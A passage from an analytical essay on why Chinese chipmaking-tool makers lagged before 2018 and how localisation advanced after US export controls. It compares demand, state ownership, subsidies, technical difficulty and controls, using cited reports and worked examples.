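AMEC first had to survive expensive lawsuits from competitors. Applied Materials sued it in 2007, alleging theft of trade secrets, and Caixin puts the cost of AMEC's defence and technical audits at $25 million. Caixin says AMEC proved that it had developed its technology independently, but the case was settled, which is weak evidence for or against that claim. DIGITIMES reports that the two companies agreed in 2010 to own a family of patents jointly. Lam sued AMEC in Taiwan in 2009 and lost repeatedly. A smaller toolmaker might have run out of money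 fighting such lawsuits, and fabs might have hesitated to buy machines from a company that could lose in court.

American parts also helped AMEC, which was a "validated end user", a company that the US trusted to receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2015 the US added another item to the list of goods AMEC could receive this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2015). AMEC could therefore build its machines with some foreign parts that Chinese suppliers might not have been able to make.

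State money is a weaker explanation for AMEC's lead. The Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015, when the company was already 11 years old, and other toolmakers with state support, such as SMEE, did much worse. SMEE is an imperfect comparison, though, because lithography is harder than etching and depends on more specialised parts.

AMEC's history partly supports the idea that toolmakers lacked orders, because demanding customers helped it improve. But it won those customers while foreign tools were freely available, so the market was not closed to a Chinese toolmaker with a good enough machine. Most other Chinese toolmakers lacked founders as experienced as AMEC's, and they needed a fab's help to make their machines good enough to sell. AMEC has since gained experience from more than 8,800 process chambers, installed on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC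 targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

### How lost orders compound

Toolmakers come at the end of the supply chain, so they also lost business each time a device maker or a chip designer bought abroad. Suppose that, if every Chinese company bought only from Chinese suppliers, the device makers' orders would lead to $10 billion of tool sales a year. Now suppose instead that device makers buy 30 per cent of their chips from Chinese designers, designers place 40 per cent of their orders with Chinese fabs, and fabs buy 10 per cent of their tools from Chinese toolmakers. The toolmakers' sales are then

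$10 billion × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.10 = $120 million,

or 1.2 per cent of the total. All these numbers are invented, and the first share is generous. Chinese chip companies' sales in 2018 equalled only 14 per cent of what Chinese device makers needed.

Toolmakers' sales would rise to $400 million if only device makers switched entirely to Chinese designers, to $300 million if only designers switched entirely to Chinese fabs, and to $1.2 billion if only fabs switched entirely to Chinese tools. The fabs' choice matters most in this example because they start out buying the smallest share from Chinese suppliers. Persuading phone makers to buy Chinese-designed chips would help toolmakers much less as long as designers had those chips made in Taiwan on foreign machines.

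The real supply chain was more complicated, because Chinese fabs also had foreign customers. SMIC earned only about 60 per cent of its revenue in China in 2019. If the fabs in the example did the same, they would buy $2 billion of tools rather than $1.2 billion, and Chinese toolmakers would sell $200 million. Toolmakers could also sell to foreign-owned fabs, as AMEC did, and subsidies let some Chinese fabs buy tools before they had orders for chips.

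### Research spending before the sanctions

CSIS found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had grown very fast since 2015, both before and after the US began imposing controls. This suggests that a lack of orders had not trapped toolmakers completely, because their research spending should otherwise have stayed low until foreign supply became uncertain in 2018.

State support explains some of this growth. Chinese fabs were also buying many more tools, so a toolmaker could grow quickly even if its market share stayed small. The figures include Naura's research on batteries and solar equipment and leave out SMEE, which is not listed. But these problems probably don't explain the whole trend, so the loop slowed Chinese toolmakers' growth but did not stop it.

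Chinese toolmakers started so small that even fast growth could leave them far behind foreign competitors for a long time. If a Chinese toolmaker spent $20 million a year on research and raised that by 30 per cent annually, while a foreign competitor started at $2 billion and raised its spending by 8 per cent, the Chinese company would need about 25 years to match the foreign one's annual research budget.

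Spending more on research also did not guarantee toolmakers time on a production line. In April 2026, TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* still named the lack of close, continuing feedback from fabs as the critical barrier for Chinese tools at advanced nodes.

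## Other explanations for the slow progress

Some writers blame China's slow progress mainly on state ownership, wasted subsidies, the difficulty of the technology, or foreign governments' refusal to share it. If one of them is right, Chinese firms might have lagged even with plenty of demanding customers, because more orders would not have saved a company that was badly run or could not get the machines it needed.

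### State firms and "hybrids"

In *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons*, Fuller (2016) attributes the slow progress to the way China finances its companies. He argues that firms favoured by the state received so much support that they had little reason to improve, while most private firms received too little to develop new technology. Multinationals had money and strict investors but little commitment to China. Most technological progress came from what Fuller calls hybrids, firms with ethnic Chinese managers, foreign finance and a strategy centred on China.

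If this is right, hybrids should do better than state firms that face the same customers. The Wuxi factory of Project 908 comes close to a controlled test. *Creating Ladders out of Chains* (Fuller 2005) describes how CSMC, a company registered in Hong Kong with managers from Taiwan, took over the factory's fabs in the late 1990s. CSMC kept the same engineers and filled the production line with orders. The state firm had therefore lacked orders partly because its managers did not know how to win them. CSMC's success was modest, though, since its technology was ten years behind the frontier and it did not plan to catch up.

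SMIC is Fuller's strongest example. By 2002, two years after its founding, it had a 130-nanometre process and was, by Fuller's count, about a year behind the world leaders. That August it employed 700 to 800 local engineers and about 620 from Taiwan and overseas, and it expected each experienced engineer to train two new ones. At Huahong's joint venture with NEC, the main state project of the time, NEC taught Chinese engineers only narrow tasks. A potential customer found in 2003 that they could not run the 350-nanometre process he needed because the technology was still in Japan.

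Some state firms had a steady customer and still failed to improve. Shanghai Belling, a state-controlled chipmaker, got about 85 per cent of its orders in 1995 from Shanghai Bell, a telecoms equipment maker that partly owned it, but people who had worked at Belling said it only guessed at its yield. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the missing-demand argument, because a steady customer gives a fab the chance to learn, but its managers still have to measure the yield and act on what they find.

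Ownership doesn't explain everything either. HiSilicon, which belonged to a Chinese company without foreign shareholders, became one of the world's best chip designers, while SMIC, a hybrid, fell further behind TSMC after 2002. Fuller (2019), in *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, argues that the government kept favouring state-owned firms and limited the hybrids' capacity to expand. But SMIC was already behind when the Big Fund bought its stake in 2015. It was only just introducing the 28-nanometre process, which TSMC had offered since 2011. State-owned companies already held shares in SMIC before then, so this timing is not decisive, but a lack of orders for new processes explains SMIC's slide at least as well.

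State ownership and missing demand mostly acted together to slow progress. Poor management helps explain why state firms' chips were inferior, and because foreign chips were available, customers did not have to wait for the state firms' chips to improve. Fuller (2021) himself argues in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* that because so much technology was on sale worldwide, Chinese alternatives that were worse and more expensive at first had little appeal.

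### Comparison with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Harjani (2024) extends Fuller's argument in *Institutional Challenges for China's Chip Industry* by asking why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan succeeded where China did not. Harjani argues that the state dominates China's chip industry but is poorly coordinated. The central government sets the goals, and ministries and local governments then adapt them to their own interests. Local officials gain more from attracting a large investment than from years of gradual improvement, so they favour companies that look impressive but have weak technology. Even within the central government, at least three high-level committees dealt with chips, and it is unclear which would have had the final say.

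This is a plausible description of Chinese politics, but the comparison with the other three is weaker. Harjani classes South Korea's industry as dominated by private companies, Taiwan's as mixed, and Japan's as dominated by the state, like China's, even though Japan succeeded. These labels also rest largely on recent policies, whereas all three built their industries decades ago with a great deal of state help. Taiwan's experience shows that state ownership by itself need not ruin a chipmaker. The foundry UMC grew out of a public research institute, and a government fund was still TSMC's largest shareholder in 2022, with 6.38 per cent.

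The three also treated foreign companies differently from China, according to VerWey. In the 1960s and 1970s, Japanese firms licensed American technology while American chipmakers could not invest directly in Japan. Japanese firms' share of the market for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose from less than 30 per cent in 1978 to nearly 75 per cent in 1986. South Korea restricted imports to protect its firms' market share and limited foreign investment outside joint ventures. China ended its tariffs on chips, exempted imported tools from tax and invited foreign companies to build fabs. This difference supports the missing-demand explanation for Japan, but only partly for South Korea, whose memory makers could not rely on buyers at home.

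Japanese and South Korean chipmakers could also afford to keep going through bad years. Japanese banks gave their country's chipmakers extra capital in downturns, and South Korean companies kept investing during the recession of 1985. Huahong gave up memory chips after heavy losses in the early 2000s. A strict foreign investor would probably not have kept it in that business either, so the financial discipline Fuller admires would not have solved this problem.

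VerWey attributes the slow progress mainly to badly allocated money and a shortage of skilled people. Some 19,000 US-trained technicians returned to Taiwan between 1980 and 1988, but many Chinese engineers who wanted to do advanced work stayed abroad or joined foreign companies in China, because few people thought Chinese chip firms could succeed. The shortage was therefore partly a result of the industry's weakness, because a fab with few orders for advanced chips could offer ambitious engineers little except money. Between 2014 and 2018, Chinese companies attracted more than 1,300 senior engineers from Taiwan with 50 per cent pay rises, subsidised flats and free trips home.

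### Wasted money

Chinese provinces and cities ran their own chip programmes, often with little regard for one another. VerWey writes that they duplicated projects and sometimes produced more than anyone wanted to buy. National tax policy was also poorly targeted, since foreign firms received more than half of the value added tax breaks meant to promote the industry.

The best-known failure is Hongxin, or HSMC, which began in Wuhan in 2017 as a joint venture with a district government. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a respected former TSMC executive, and bought a lithography machine from ASML only one generation behind the most advanced type. According to Harjani, Hongxin received 15.3 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) of state money in almost three years and never made a chip. Harjani describes its founders as industry outsiders with criminal intent. Chiang resigned in July 2020, and the district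 government took over the company.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a holding company under Tsinghua University, bought more than 20 firms between 2013 and 2019 and took on more debt than it could repay. Harjani reports that the Big Fund paid it more than 50 billion yuan between 2018 and 2021, about 15 per cent of what the fund raised in its first two phases. By July 2021, Unigroup owed about 200 billion yuan and was in bankruptcy proceedings. Investigators later detained Unigroup's former chairman, and in 2022 they opened corruption inquiries into executives of the Big Fund, including its head, Ding Wenwu. These inquiries do not prove that the executives were guilty, and even a corrupt investment can pay for a working factory.

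These cases are weak evidence about the years before 2018, because most of the money was paid out later. Even without waste, the Big Fund's first phase was small compared with the big memory makers' investments. A well-run fab would also have spent much of its subsidy on foreign machines, as SMIC did. Less waste could have given China more working fabs, and perhaps cheaper chips, without giving Chinese toolmakers many more orders.

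Toolmakers had a different problem with the Big Fund, which gave them little money and split it among many companies. Fuller says that 14 equipment and materials companies shared 4.2 per cent of the first phase's funding, while Ebrahimi puts the share at 6 per cent. By Fuller's figure, each company received an average of about 416 million yuan (roughly $60 million) over several years.

Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, partly defends the scattered spending. Local governments back rival firms, and many waste money, but the competition forces the better ones to cut costs and improve. Hefei backed the memory maker CXMT. Wuhan, where Hongxin failed, also produced YMTC. Ho places YMTC at the world frontier in flash memory, the type that stores data in phones. Its success counts against Fuller's 2019 forecast that heavy spending on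 state-owned firms was unlikely to reach the frontier.

Local governments competed in this wasteful way both before and after 2018. If waste had been the main obstacle, it should have kept holding Chinese firms back after 2018, but they grew. The comparison is imperfect because their budgets also grew, but it suggests that waste made progress more expensive without preventing it.

### Export controls and blocked takeovers before 2018

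Another explanation is that China had restricted access to foreign technology, but this seems to directly contradict the missing-demand explanation, which is that Chinese companies could buy that technology too easily. The United States and its allies did restrict sales to China long before 2018. During the Cold War, they blocked advanced chip technology through a joint committee called CoCom, although VerWey notes that China could not have used the technology at the time. CoCom ended in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, left more to each member's discretion.

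Export controls seem to have had little effect on Chinese chipmaking in this period, so they probably don't explain much of SMIC's later lag. In 2002, the US Congress's audit office found that American agencies tried to keep China two generations behind the most advanced chipmaking, according to VerWey. But the same report found that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not stopped China from getting tools, because no other member saw a reason for concern. Chinese fabs in the 1990s also mostly wanted tools too old for the controls to cover, and the controls did not prevent SMIC's quick rise to within a year of the frontier in 2002.

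Export controls may have done more damage by influencing whom Chinese companies chose as partners. In the 1990s, Huahong passed over bids from the American companies IBM and Rockwell, partly because it feared they could not export the necessary equipment. It chose NEC, which then kept the important knowledge to itself. IBM might have been just as secretive, so it is unclear how much Huahong lost.

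Chinese companies also tried to buy foreign chip firms, and the US stopped several deals on security grounds. Tsinghua Unigroup's $23 billion bid for Micron, the American memory maker, collapsed in 2015. The US then blocked the sale of Lattice, a chip designer, to a fund with Chinese state money in 2017, and the sale of Xcerra, which made chip-testing equipment, in early 2018. Buying Micron would have given China a leading memory company at once, but it would not have raised the made-in-China share because Micron's fabs were abroad. After failing to buy a leading memory maker, Unigroup invested in YMTC. The refusals may therefore have delayed China's progress in memory by several years while also leading it to build its own producer.

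These attempted takeovers came too late to explain the slow progress of the 1990s and 2000s. The older export controls are consistent with the missing-demand explanation. Chinese toolmakers could hope to compete only in older tools, but Washington let American companies sell those tools to China, so the toolmakers still faced foreign rivals. Chinese fabs, meanwhile, could not count on getting the newest machines. The controls could therefore slow both toolmakers and fabs, though poor enforcement abroad weakened the effect on fabs.

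### The difficulty of the technology

Chipmaking is unusually hard for newcomers, whatever their government does. *Role of Science and Technology Institutions in Limited Catch-up*, a book chapter on China's industry, gives three reasons. Chipmakers innovate often, so the technology a newcomer has to match keeps advancing. New techniques build on earlier ones, so experience is hard to replace. And standard chips sell in a single market, with no separate low end where a newcomer can start. Harjani adds that carmakers innovate more slowly, which gives new companies more time to catch up.

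On this account, China should have made the least progress in the hardest segments. Gregory Allen's CSIS paper cites a September 2024 review by the equity research firm Bernstein that found roughly this pattern. Bernstein expected China to beat its Made in China 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. Its optimism about manufacturing presumably rests on a different measure from the made-in-China share. Allen concludes that a segment's complexity predicts China's progress better than export controls do.

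Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, found a similar pattern in chipmaking tools. Chinese companies had made progress in etching and deposition but had no commercial presence in lithography. In inspection and measurement, they had managed little beyond simple tasks, such as checking wafers before production. Fuller counts these among the areas with the highest technical barriers.

A lack of demand would produce almost the same ranking, because lost orders accumulate along the supply chain and toolmakers are at the end of it. Fabs are also most cautious about the tools that affect yield most, which tend to be the hardest to build. Bernstein's finding therefore fits both explanations. Chip-design software and memory chips provide a clearer test, because technical difficulty and demand are less closely linked there.

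Chip-design software can be made without cleanrooms or precise optics, yet Chinese suppliers sold only $77 million worth in 2019, about 10 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Fuller. The world's three leading suppliers, which help foundries prepare each new process, had about 73 per cent of the global market in 2018, and the two largest spend 30 per cent or more of their revenue on research. Newcomers therefore struggle largely because they lack the knowledge and income that the leaders get from their customers. KLA, the leading maker of inspection and measurement tools, has a similar advantage, because it uses data from its machines in advanced fabs to make them more precise. In both cases, the technology was hard for Chinese companies to master partly because they lacked demand for their products.

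Memory is a better example of difficulty alone slowing progress. VerWey points out that memory chips have long production runs, large Chinese demand and lower technical barriers than other integrated circuits. Chinese device makers could have bought Chinese memory if its price and quality had been right, but Chinese-owned firms had no commercial production by 2018. They had started late and entry was extremely expensive, which orders alone could not have solved. Unigroup planned to invest $24 billion in YMTC, more than the Big Fund raised in its first phase.

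Latecomers can catch up, as Samsung and TSMC did and SMIC nearly did in 2002, but leading-edge chipmaking has become much more expensive since then. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) still put SMIC about five years behind the leaders in the most advanced processors, close to VerWey's estimate for 2017. By then SMIC's customers had more reason to buy from Chinese companies, although tighter export controls were also holding the company back.

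### Why open access did not stop solar cells and electric cars

China became a leader in solar cells and electric cars while its companies could use foreign technology, which seems to contradict the missing-demand explanation. According to CSIS, the US put no export controls on the machines that make silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. Allen attributes the difference to the far greater complexity of chipmaking tools.

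Buyers also lose much less from a slightly inferior solar panel. Suppose a foreign panel produces 300 watts, costs $150 and takes another $150 to install, so its power costs $1 per watt. A Chinese panel that produces 285 watts is then worth $285 installed, or $135 before installation. It can win the order with a discount of a little over 10 per cent. In the earlier example of a phone with a $20 processor, the inferior chip reduced the phone's price by $15, so the chipmaker would have needed to offer a discount of more than 75 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

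A new solar company could therefore sell a cheap, slightly worse panel and improve it while earning money. European subsidies, above all in Germany, also created a large market for such panels in the 2000s. Chinese solar companies could thus win enough orders to learn from, despite foreign competition.

In the car industry, foreign companies never had free access to Chinese buyers. For more than a decade before mid-2018, China charged a 25 per cent tariff on most imported cars, and foreign carmakers could produce there only through joint ventures with Chinese companies. In the later 2010s, China also in effect limited electric-car subsidies to cars with batteries from a list of approved makers, none of them foreign. This gave Chinese battery makers such as CATL the kind of protected market that Chinese toolmakers lacked.

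Protection alone was not enough. The tariff and the joint-venture rule also covered petrol cars, yet Chinese brands stayed well behind the leading foreign ones for decades. Electric motors and batteries made much of the foreign companies' experience with engines less valuable. Chipmaking has had no comparable change in technology since 2000, so the leading toolmakers could keep building on their experience.

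Before 2018, the size of China's home market did little for Chinese chip suppliers, because their potential customers bought abroad. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends #24* (2025) notes that people in the chip industry still disagree about whether China can repeat its electric car success in chips. Optimists point to state support and the size of the home market.

Foreign companies sometimes bought from Chinese suppliers as well as competing with Chinese companies. Tesla expanded its manufacturing in China from late 2018. In 2024, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by CSIS said that more than 95 per cent of the parts for Tesla's Shanghai factory were local. More than 60 Chinese suppliers had also joined Tesla's global supply chain. Samsung and other foreign chipmakers, by contrast, mostly equipped their Chinese fabs with the machines they already used at home.

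## What changed once foreign supply became uncertain, 2018 to 2026

The ZTE ban of April 2018 gave Chinese companies a reason to doubt that they could always buy abroad. If the missing-demand explanation is right, Chinese suppliers should then have won more orders and improved faster. They did, though unevenly. The effect of this doubt is hard to separate from other changes, because foreign governments also stopped some sales altogether, Beijing raised its subsidies and pressed companies to buy Chinese, and the Chinese market for chipmaking tools almost quadrupled between 2018 and 2025.

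### From one company to a whole country

These were the main restrictions from April 2018 on:

| Date | Measure | What Chinese companies lost |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | US ban on sales to ZTE (until July) | ZTE: American parts |
| May 2019 | Huawei's addition to the Entity List | Huawei: American goods, unless the seller has a licence |
| July 2019 | Dutch cancellation of an export licence, at US urging | SMIC: extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines |
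| 2020 | US rule on goods made abroad with American technology | Huawei: chips from TSMC |
| December 2020 | SMIC's addition to the Entity List | SMIC: American tools needed only for 10 nanometres and below |
| October 2022 | US controls on all of China | Fabs: American tools and expert help for advanced chips. Toolmakers: American parts and advice |
| 2023 | Dutch and Japanese controls, wider US controls | Fabs: ASML's better immersion lithography machines and some Japanese tools |
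| December 2024 | US controls on high-bandwidth memory | Chip designers: the fast memory that AI chips need |

The 2020 rule could stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company, because it applied to foreign goods that depended on American technology. Dan Wang's *China's Sputnik Moment?* (2021) describes it as a highly complex rule written for Huawei alone. US officials have kept revising the later controls. According to CSIS (2025), they widened them in October 2023 after Nvidia responded to the first version by selling China slightly slower chips. The most recent change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it tightens, among other things, the checks on foundries that make advanced chips for designers Washington has not approved.

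American companies could generally keep selling older tools to China throughout these changes, as Allen points out in the CSIS paper that gives most of the dates above. Until October 2022, most Chinese fabs could still buy almost any tool they were able to use. A fab that switched to Chinese tools in those years was responding to the threat of losing foreign supply, to pressure from Beijing or to a better Chinese product. The same is largely true today of fabs that make older chips.

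### YMTC prepares for a ban

The memory maker YMTC started working to replace American technology before any significant US control applied to it. In 2019, YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working on this full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites. YMTC also formed several large partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. It had seen the US cut off Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory maker, in late 2018, after which Jinhua failed.

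The search itself was an inexpensive precaution compared with the $24 billion that Unigroup had planned to invest in YMTC. If each of the 800 people cost $50,000 a year (an invented figure), the total was $40 million a year. Running less proven machines probably cost far more. But YMTC had barely begun production and was still equipping its lines, so it could try Chinese tools without removing foreign ones that already worked.

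YMTC's caution proved justified when the US put it on the Entity List in December 2022. It now plans to buy up to 70 per cent of the equipment for its fourth fab from Chinese suppliers, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Sherri Wang, 2026). That share is much higher than in its existing fabs.

### Huawei turns to SMIC

Huawei prepared for a ban, but it moved its best processors to SMIC only when the ban left it no choice. After the US put it on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei stockpiled American chips, eventually enough for several years, according to Allen. It also moved a mid-range phone processor to SMIC, which could make it nearly as well as TSMC could, but left its best processors with TSMC. After the 2020 rule closed TSMC to Huawei, it turned to SMIC for those too, and SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's 2023 phone.

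The ban also shrank Huawei, the customer SMIC was gaining. Dan Wang wrote in 2021 that Huawei's phone sales were collapsing and that the company had moved into less profitable work, such as car parts and technology for fish farms. For about three years, Huawei had no foundry that could make it a new top-range phone processor. By the time SMIC won Huawei orders it could not have won before 2020, Huawei had lost much of its phone business.

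Huawei still had plenty of cash, which made it a valuable customer for smaller suppliers. Dan Wang compares its role with NASA's in the early American chip industry. Chinese companies that previously had no chance of selling to Huawei now received its orders, money and technical advice. Before 2018, few Chinese suppliers had an anchor customer like this.

SMIC printed its 7-nanometre processor with older foreign lithography machines, because it could not get EUV machines and no Chinese company sold an older type that was good enough. Huawei therefore still depended on foreign tools after it turned to a Chinese foundry. It has since set up toolmaking subsidiaries. Allen takes a 2022 Huawei patent on EUV lithography as one sign that the company is investing heavily in this field.

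### Orders that went to other foreign companies

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024) describes Chinese fabs as buying from anywhere but the United States, and reports that toolmakers from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea have won customers in China as a result. The fabs have avoided American suppliers even for older tools that the controls do not cover, because the rules are complicated and may change again.

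CSIS discloses that two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for this research. Both lose sales when Chinese fabs buy elsewhere, so they have an interest in the conclusion that controls hurt American firms. But Chinese fabs did have foreign alternatives to American tools, which limited how much Chinese toolmakers could gain from fear of a cutoff alone. As long as only the United States seemed likely to cut off supplies, a fab manager could reduce the risk by buying a proven Japanese machine. That became less safe in 2023, when Japan put 23 types of tool under export control.

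### What Chinese newspapers wrote

The ZTE ban also changed how Chinese officials talked about technology. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) measures how common certain terms were each month in 482,220 Chinese newspaper articles. The articles appeared in more than 650 newspapers between 2005 and 2021 and had "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title. One group of terms concerned the security of information and networks. Another concerned self-reliance and included "chokepoint", the word Chinese officials use for a technology that a foreign government could cut off.

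The security terms became much more common after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures began. The self-reliance terms rose in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban, and again a year later, when the US put Huawei on the Entity List. Before 2018, only security-focused newspapers had shown much interest in self-reliance, and only occasionally. Afterwards, general, economic and industrial newspapers all began writing about it, while mentions of international cooperation levelled off and then fell.

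Tan and colleagues argue that the shock helped the leadership bring divided ministries into line. The commerce and foreign ministries had tended to favour openness, while the planning commission and the army worried more about dependence. This division may help explain why Beijing had funded Chinese toolmakers while offering tax breaks that made foreign tools cheaper.

The timing is good evidence that American actions mattered. Xi Jinping had taken power in late 2012, more than five years before use of the self-reliance terms rose sharply, and the balance of power between the two countries did not change suddenly in one month. But the party and the state own the newspapers, so the half a million articles can't be counted as independent opinions. A single instruction from propaganda officials could have changed thousands of them. The dispute over American tariffs was also growing in the spring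 of 2018, so the effect of the ZTE ban is hard to isolate.

The study is also a limited test of the missing-demand explanation because it measures what officials wrote, not what companies bought. To check that the change went beyond rhetoric, Tan and colleagues counted laws and policy documents from the highest party and state bodies, and found a similar rise in the use of "chokepoint" from 2018. But the state had wanted self-sufficiency for decades, and before 2018 the harder task was persuading the companies that placed the orders.

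### How many of the tools are Chinese

Figures for Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market range from under 10 per cent to 35 per cent, mainly because they cover different years and count different things. The figures below from the research firm MIR appear in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), a Chinese trade article based on a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Those from JW Insights, a Chinese analysis firm, appear in 이.

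| Estimate by | What it counts | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | Fab tools, by purchase value | 10% (2021) | 21% (2025) |
| MIR | Etching tools, by purchase value | 10% (2021) | 37% (2025) |
| MIR | Cleaning tools, by purchase value | 23% (2021) | 30% (2025) |
| CSIS | Chipmaking tools, by purchase value | – | 9.6% (2023) |
| JW Insights | Chipmaking tools, by purchase value | – | 23% (2025) |
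| JW Insights | Chipmaking tools, by installed machines | 25% (2024) | 35% (2025) |

MIR and JW Insights nearly agree on the share by value in 2025. The 35 per cent figure is higher because it is a share of machines, not of money spent. If Chinese tools were 35 per cent of the machines but 23 per cent of the money, the average Chinese machine cost about 55 per cent as much as the average foreign one. Chinese toolmakers mostly sell simpler types of machine, so this ratio doesn't show how prices compare for the same type, such as etching machines.

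The 35 per cent figure makes more sense as the Chinese share of the machines that fabs installed during 2025, which is how Sherri Wang seems to understand it. 이 describes it as the Chinese share of all machines already in the fabs, but that share could hardly rise by ten percentage points in one year. The total number of machines would have had to grow by 15 per cent even if every machine added in 2025 had been Chinese, and by 40 per cent if 60 per cent of them had been.

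CSIS's figure of 9.6 per cent for 2023 looks low compared with MIR's figures. If MIR's rate rose by the same percentage each year, it would have been about 14.5 per cent in 2023, close to Bernstein's 15 per cent estimate, which Allen also mentions. The true figure for that year was therefore probably between 10 and 15 per cent.

Mixing these measures can make the change look much larger than it was. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, 2026) puts the Chinese share at only 10 to 15 per cent before the controls tightened and says it rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The first range fits estimates by purchase value, while the later figures match the count of installed machines. By value, the share roughly doubled in four years, which is still fast.

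They also say 35 per cent beats the Made in China 2025 target of 30 per cent. But that target applied to equipment for 20 to 14 nanometre processes, and Allen found in 2024 that Chinese firms sold almost only tools for older processes.

It is also unclear whether the 70 per cent in YMTC's plan for its fourth fab refers to the number of machines or to spending. If it refers to machines, and Chinese machines again cost 55 per cent as much as foreign ones on average, they would make up about 56 per cent of the fab's spending on tools, still more than twice the national rate. By comparison, South Korean tools make up only about 20 per cent of the machines installed in South Korea's fabs, according to 이, although Samsung and SK Hynix are among the world's most advanced chipmakers.

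### Gains in etching, almost none in lithography

Chinese toolmakers also increased their share of world sales, according to CSET and Dohmen and Feldgoise's 2026 update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*.

| Share of world sales | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching and cleaning tools | under 3% | almost 9% | 10.2% |
| Deposition tools | 2% | 7% | 9.8% |
| Lithography tools | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.2% |

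These figures come from a different source, so they offer a rough check on the localisation rates. China bought about 37 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools in 2025. If it bought that share of each type of tool, and Chinese toolmakers sold only in China, then by value they supplied about 28 per cent of the etching and cleaning tools bought there and 26 per cent of the deposition tools. MIR's rates for etching and cleaning are somewhat higher. Shivakumar and colleagues put the Chinese share at 40 per cent for etching and deposition, which is hard to reconcile with the world sales figures.

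The largest jump was in polishing machines, where the Chinese share of world sales rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023. One company, Hwatsing, accounted for nearly all of it. Hwatsing grew out of research that began at Tsinghua University in 2000. It told investors that SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT were using its machines and helping its research. The controls of October 2022 were probably not the main cause of the jump, because qualification takes so long that many of the machines fabs bought in 2023 had probably started trials in 2021 or 2022.

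Advanced lithography is the best test of whether demand is enough to produce Chinese suppliers, because Chinese fabs have had no foreign source of EUV machines since 2019. Any Chinese company that could make one would have had eager customers, but by 2026 none had one on sale. Even in i-line lithography, an older type used for simple chips, Chinese toolmakers had only 4 per cent of world sales in 2024.

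China has made some progress that these sales figures miss. According to Shivakumar and colleagues, scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. In November 2026, SMEE showed new lithography machines for fabs and said that more than 90 per cent of their key components were Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). SMEE says the machines are moving into volume production. The high share of Chinese parts protects SMEE from export controls, but fabs still have to test how well the machines work.

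### More sales, thinner profits

Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). Their gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the machines, mostly did not improve. Hsiao adds that the two largest increases in profit came largely from items unrelated to selling equipment.

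Learning by doing should have lowered costs and raised margins, but Chinese toolmakers may have cut prices to compete with one another or spent more on supporting new customers. A fab that feels obliged to buy Chinese tools can still choose among several suppliers. Weak margins leave toolmakers less money for research.

### Stockpiles of foreign tools

Fear of controls also led Chinese fabs to buy more foreign tools while they could. Allen found that the combined Chinese revenue of the three largest American toolmakers grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. The same was true of ASML and the leading Japanese companies over the period. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to absorb the tools they already had bought. Many of those tools had probably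 not been installed yet.

Stockpiling can distort localisation rates measured by purchase value. Suppose a fab needs 100 equally expensive machines a year, 15 of them Chinese. If it fears a ban and buys two years' worth of foreign machines in the first year, it buys 170 foreign and 15 Chinese machines that year, and the localisation rate falls to 8 per cent. In the second year it buys only the 15 Chinese machines, and the rate rises to 100 per cent, although the fab installs the same mix in both years. China's actual purchases never swung this much, but stockpiling may have lowered the rates for 2023 and 2024 and raised the rate for 2025.

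Japan's five largest toolmakers sold 12 per cent less in China in the year to March 2026, their first recorded decline there, according to 芯智讯. The Chinese tool market hardly changed in 2025, at $49.3 billion, so other suppliers must have gained. 芯智讯 attributes the Japanese decline to Chinese toolmakers, although earlier stockpiling probably contributed. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue, for example, fell from a peak of half in 2024 to 27 per cent in early 2026.

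The large American toolmakers' sales in China were still growing at that time. If fabs had been replacing foreign tools mainly out of fear of Washington, American companies should have lost sales before Japanese ones. Some Japanese tools may be easier to replace. The main losers were the three companies that sell tools for turning wafers into chips, including cleaning tools and furnaces, in which Chinese toolmakers are fairly strong. Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, increased its sales by about 20 per cent.

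### Dan Wang and Gregory Allen on the cause

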